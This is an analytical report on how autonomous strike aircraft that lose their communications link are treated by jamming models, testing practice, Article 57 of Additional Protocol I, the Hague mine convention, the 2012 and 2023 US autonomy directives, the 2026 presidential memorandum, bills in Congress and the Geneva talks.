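An enemy that watches enough flights can learn that aircraft that lose contact turn for home after an hour, or stop firing after 30 minutes. Banerjee and Ulukus assume that the jammer knows the sender's method, and find that a fixed schedule does badly because the jammer knows who is due an update in each slot and can block them all in turn. If the sender chooses at random, the jammer knows only the odds. This divides their lower limit on the average age of the receivers' information by the number of receivers, so by 20 for 20 vehicles.

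Planners could vary expiry times between flights. Headquarters would keep a record of each aircraft's setting, so friendly forces could still predict what the aircraft would do. The variation should only shorten the period that staff approved, because a longer one would give the aircraft a permission that nobody had judged safe.

Banerjee and Ulukus also show that with one channel the contest has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever the two sides choose, at least one could gain by changing its choice alone. They can solve it only if the sender commits first and the jammer responds. A designer can copy that order by assuming that the enemy will know the rule. The same instability appears outside the model. A 2024 NDU Press article surveys 11 ways to overcome drone defences and predicts that the value of each will change as the defences do.

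Changing the rule to stay ahead of an enemy requires more testing. The Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) quotes an American directive on autonomous weapons that may require testers to examine each new or revised operating state. Changing how a weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. Varying a number within a range that testers have already covered should require less testing than adding a new way to regain permission.

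### What testers have measured

Official test procedures cover part of the problem. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) includes electronic attack in operational testing and calls for evaluation under adversarial attack, though it does not yet apply to systems that use reinforcement learning or generative AI. Oktenli also wants testers to plot a weapon's permissions over time while they attack it. The plot would show whether permissions shrink at the declared point and whether pulses of interference restore them too early.

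Nobody appears to have published such a plot for a real vehicle. The published accounts of the CODE flights do not describe any permissions lapsing or returning.

Oktenli's own results come from software. *HMAA* (2026) calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how much authority a machine should have, based on the operator, the context, the threat and trust in the sensors, with hysteresis. It leaves hardware tests for later. *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a version for uncrewed aircraft that ran 250 times in a browser simulation, in scenarios that included loss of the radio link. Its authority level changed in about 150 milliseconds, measured on a simulated clock.

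In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a funding proposal to DARPA, Oktenli reports unsafe actions in 3.4% of cases over 350 simulated runs, against 42.3% for a simple threshold. He says that no dataset of such changes in authority exists for a physical machine, and proposes to collect one in 75 runs of a $484 rover, some of them with disrupted communications. He defines an unsafe action in those runs as a command that exceeds the speed or turning rate allowed at the current level of authority. This would test whether the rover obeys its limits, but it would not count attacks made with an outdated no-strike list.

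## What law and policy require of a weapon that cannot be reached

Law and policy limit what a commander may leave a weapon to do after it loses communications, even if the commander has weighed missed strikes against wrongful ones and allowed for jamming. The law of war requires attackers to take precautions to protect civilians, and United States policy limits how much a weapon may do without an operator. Neither contains a general requirement to hold fire when the link fails, but people disagree about how far the limits go.

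### The duties to verify and to cancel

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions required in an attack. Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and does not have special protection, as a hospital does. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and they must not go ahead if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under a separate paragraph, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack that has already begun if it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

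The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It still accepts a duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, so its forces face much the same questions.

The duty to verify a target depends on what staff can find out before launch. The strike on the school at Minab relied on an old record, which raises a question about that duty. The duty to cancel an attack depends on what staff learn afterwards, as at Kunduz, where warnings arrived while the gunship was still firing.

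The duty to cancel becomes relevant to the strike aircraft at 07:20, when staff learn of the clinic 400 metres from the radar. The radar is still a lawful target, so the clinic does not by itself make the attack unlawful. Staff must judge whether the harm they now expect to patients is excessive, and with a small, accurate bomb it may not be. If the enemy has moved the radar to a spot beside the clinic, the attack is much harder to justify.

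Article 57 protects civilians, so it has little bearing on the FSCL. An aircraft that bombs short of the new line without coordinating breaks its own side's rules and may kill friendly troops, but it does not breach this article. The law of war therefore bears mainly on one of the three outdated constraints in the example, the no-strike list.

### When nobody can cancel

The staff might conclude at 07:20 that the attack has to stop. On one reading of Article 57, their duty to cancel it lapses because they have no means of doing so. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law likewise describes a duty to do everything feasible to cancel. Armies have long fired shells and cruise missiles that nobody can recall, and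 few lawyers think them unlawful for that reason. On this reading, the attack at 08:15 is lawful if the planners were careful enough before take-off.

The British wording fits an uncrewed aircraft awkwardly. Staff at headquarters have the authority to cancel an attack but no practical possibility of doing so. The aircraft's software could lock the weapon at any moment, but it has only the powers that planners gave it. Planners can extend those powers before launch, for example by programming the software to stop the attack if the camera detects ambulances.

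The other reading is that planners must meet the duty beforehand, through the weapon's design and limits on the time and area of the attack. The text supports this reading by requiring precautions in the choice of weapons and methods, and by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians at the start of the article. The reading also fits the ICRC's view that a commander must assess in advance every strike an autonomous weapon might make. Its supporters can add that, on the first reading, an attacker could escape the duty to cancel by choosing a weapon that nobody can reach.

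Applied strictly, though, this reading would prohibit much that states treat as lawful. A cruise missile may fly for over an hour with no link and no time limit on its permission to strike. The duty to cancel also arises only when a problem becomes apparent, whereas a lease locks the weapon even if none has. In the invented fleet, 36 of the 40 attacks that the default stopped would have broken no constraint, and Article 57 does not require anyone to suspend a lawful attack.

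The two readings differ less when "feasible" is given its usual meaning. The United Kingdom defined it as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Even if the duty to cancel lapsed at 07:00, planners chose the aircraft, the bomb and the lost-link routine earlier, when they had alternatives. If they expected jamming and could have fitted a 30-minute lease without much harm to the mission, leaving it out might itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. That argument is strong for a fixed radar that commanders can attack again tomorrow, but much weaker for a launcher that is about to fire. Lawyers on both sides therefore end up comparing V with H, and the treaty sets no figure for either.

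Other precautions still apply after the link is lost. Article 57 requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The staff have 55 minutes, from 07:20 to 08:15, to telephone the clinic, and under either reading they must consider doing so.

### Mines that had to become harmless

Hague Convention VIII of 1907, the mine treaty that the ICRC cites as a precedent, limits how long some weapons may stay dangerous after their users stop controlling them. Article 1 forbids unanchored automatic contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they have missed.

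The one-hour limit starts when control ends, as a lost-link timer would. Under the same limit, the strike aircraft would have had to lock its weapons at 08:00, 15 minutes before it reached the radar. The 30-minute lease was stricter because it limited the age of the data, and it ran out at 07:15.

The convention also requires belligerents to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If the mines are no longer under surveillance, belligerents must notify shipowners of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. A headquarters that publishes the route of an out-of-contact aircraft gives other users of the airspace a similar warning.

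People who want the duty to cancel met beforehand can cite this precedent as evidence that states once accepted a built-in expiry for a weapon they could no longer control. Their opponents can answer that states needed a special treaty to get one, which suggests that the general rules do not contain it. That answer is not decisive, because Article 57 came 70 years after the convention. The precedent is also an imperfect match for a weapon sent against a radar that planners chose. A drifting mine may sink any ship that touches it, so it is closer to a weapon that searches an area and attacks what it finds. The convention covers only mines and torpedoes, and applies only in wars where every belligerent has joined it.

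### The sentence missing from the 2023 directive

American policy is, or at least was, more specific about lost links. The policy is Directive 3000.09 of the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive separates semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets on their own once activated. The strike aircraft is semi-autonomous because people chose the radar as its target.

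The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The aircraft could therefore carry on to the radar under its last orders, but it could not look for something else to attack. However, three senior officials could approve weapons intended for uses outside the policy.

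That sentence does not appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, went through the new text clause by clause in *Noteworthy*. He limited his comments to the most significant changes and did not mention the sentence's removal.

Its removal may have changed less than it seems, because other wording applies to most of the same cases. Semi-autonomous weapons are now exempt from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to function as autonomous weapons. An aircraft that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has such a mode, so senior officials must normally approve it before formal development and again before fielding. They must also check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, such as a clinic beside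 a radar.

The 2012 and 2023 directives differ more in how they treat mistakes. Suppose an aircraft receives only half its messages and, because of a design oversight, its software attacks a second radar that nobody selected. That design would have broken a specific rule in the 2012 directive. Under the 2023 directive, the attack is an unintended engagement, and the department has a general duty to keep those at an acceptable level.

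The 2023 text is clearer about what counts as choosing a target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target does not count as a group. An aircraft ordered to attack any radar of a certain model is therefore selecting its own targets. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the directive. He also points out that any one of the approving officials can now ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in urgent cases, whereas previously they had to ask together.

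### Stopping, or obtaining an answer

Another clause became stricter for a weapon that nobody can reach. The 2012 directive required weapons to complete an engagement within a time consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators or, if they could not, to terminate it or "seek" more input from an operator before continuing. The 2023 directive adds geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the limit on time. Scharre concludes from this that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

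It also replaces "seek" with "obtain". Under the old wording, a lawyer could have argued that an aircraft with a broken receiver met the requirement by transmitting a request for input, even if it got no answer. Such an aircraft cannot obtain input, so the new wording requires it to terminate the engagement.

Suppose the orders in the example allow an attack on the radar's stored position between 08:10 and 08:20. The aircraft may attack if it arrives at 08:15, but if a headwind delays it until 08:25, it must break off, even if nothing near the radar has changed.

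The added phrase about operational constraints is harder to apply, because the directive does not specify whose intentions count, or at what time. By 08:15 the land commander does not want an uncoordinated strike short of the new FSCL, so the attack violates the clause if commanders' current intentions count. It complies if what counts is their intentions at 05:30, when planners closed the data load. Software can check only the earlier intentions. Planners could reduce the difference between the two by including an age limit among the loaded constraints, such as an order not to attack near the front on data more than 30 minutes old. The aircraft would then have to stop when the limit passed. On this reading, the directive requires weapons to respect a restrictive default that a commander has set, but does not itself require one.

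Its requirements have also softened. In 2012, testing and training had to ensure that weapons behaved this way, but since 2023 they have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons do.

Opponents of restrictive defaults can point to the 2023 glossary. Communications degradation was already listed as a cause of failure in 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The newer definition adds that minimising failure means reducing the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements to an acceptable level without giving up the mission, not cutting the risk as far as possible by "never engaging targets". This defeats the argument that a weapon must hold fire as long as any risk remains, but it doesn't forbid a 30-minute lease, since a weapon with a lease still attacks whenever its data are fresh enough. The glossary gives no figure for "acceptable", though the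 directive requires a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Such a threshold would serve as p in the earlier formula.

The directive may come closest to requiring a restrictive default for supervised weapons, which select their own targets while an operator watches and can intervene. The 2012 version let forces use them without senior review only to defend crewed sites and vehicles. Scharre explains that people beside such a weapon could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version also allows supervision over a network, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Operators must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even when the weapon fails, and communications degradation counts as a cause of failure. These definitions suggest that a weapon supervised only by radio needs a way to stop itself when the radio fails. Yet these weapons are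 defensive, and the earlier comparison of missions gave no time limit on firing for defensive weapons.

The table shows what each rule requires of the aircraft in the example, first when the radar is in its original place and then when it has moved.

| Rule | Attack at the stored position, 08:15 | Search for a radar after it has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57, if the duty to cancel lapses | Allowed if planners took feasible precautions | Allowed only if planners could judge the likely attacks in advance |
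| Article 57, if the duty must be met beforehand | Allowed only if planners assessed the strike as one that nobody could recall | Allowed only within a time and area that planners had assessed |
| 2012 directive | Allowed | Barred if the aircraft selects the target, unless senior officials approve |
| 2023 directive | Allowed within the set time, area and other constraints | Needs senior review if the aircraft selects the target, and must stop outside the set area |

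### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered another update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and requires a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new text had come to public notice by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest known. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the rules may stay secret.

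The memorandum does not mention lost links, but two of its definitions would lead the drafters to different conclusions about them. It requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the system and its results and take corrective action. Nobody can do either while an aircraft is out of contact. The AI must also be robust, meaning that it maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. A drafter who gave more weight to control would have the aircraft hold fire, while one who gave more weight to robustness would have it carry on. Correcting the software after the aircraft lands might also count as control, since the definition sets no time limit.

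The memorandum's general aim is speed, and it tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He valued the 2023 directive partly because it limits weapons geographically and allows for termination. He also warned that an incident could cost the United States its bases or overflight rights in an allied country, which gives an enemy a reason to provoke one by manipulating weapons fielded in a hurry. An enemy could do this, for example, by jamming a strike aircraft and then moving a launcher into a town.

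Others have focused on the definitions, which determine whether a vehicle that changes its behaviour out of contact needs senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS would extend the definition of a weapon system to the whole chain of software that leads to a strike. Reviewers could then examine the system that delivers the no-strike list as well as the aircraft that carries it.

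### Proposals in Congress

Congress may put some of these rules into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 10 June that would turn the 2023 review process into a statute. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, include methods of intervention or termination, have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and keep records of target selection. The bill would also set up a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

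It matters whether these requirements apply to the design or to every minute of a flight. A strike aircraft with a working radio at take-off allows supervision, but nobody can supervise it for the 75 minutes after 07:00. It could continue without contact if the law required only the capability for supervision, but not if the law required supervision throughout. A timer that locks the weapon could reasonably count as a method of termination, but a mechanism for manual control is useless until the link returns. Records of near misses would help with the shortage of data if the military counted attacks that broke a changed constraint without hurting anyone as near misses.

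The House committee's version would also tell the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it would leave more to the department. Liang described the Senate provisions' path to final passage as uncertain. Their prospects may improve now that Democrats have won both chambers in the November elections. Senator Jack Reed, who co-sponsored the bill on which most of the provisions are based, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

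### The talks in Geneva

International negotiators have produced no binding rule on lost links. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states said in a joint statement to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text. At the review conference in November 2026, states agreed to two more years of talks but no mandate for a binding treaty.

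The proposals would lead to different defaults for a weapon that loses contact. A treaty along the ICRC's lines, which made weapons neutralise themselves where nobody can intervene, would come close to the mine convention's expiry rule. Turkey's looser standard of control would allow a weapon to keep operating.

National and alliance policies don't resolve the difference. The Cove quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both are general enough for a planner to defend either a 30-minute lease or a flight to the target without contact. The Geneva talks are due to finish in late 2028. Until then, each government decides how long its weapons may act out of contact, within the limits of Article 57 or the customary rules that match it.
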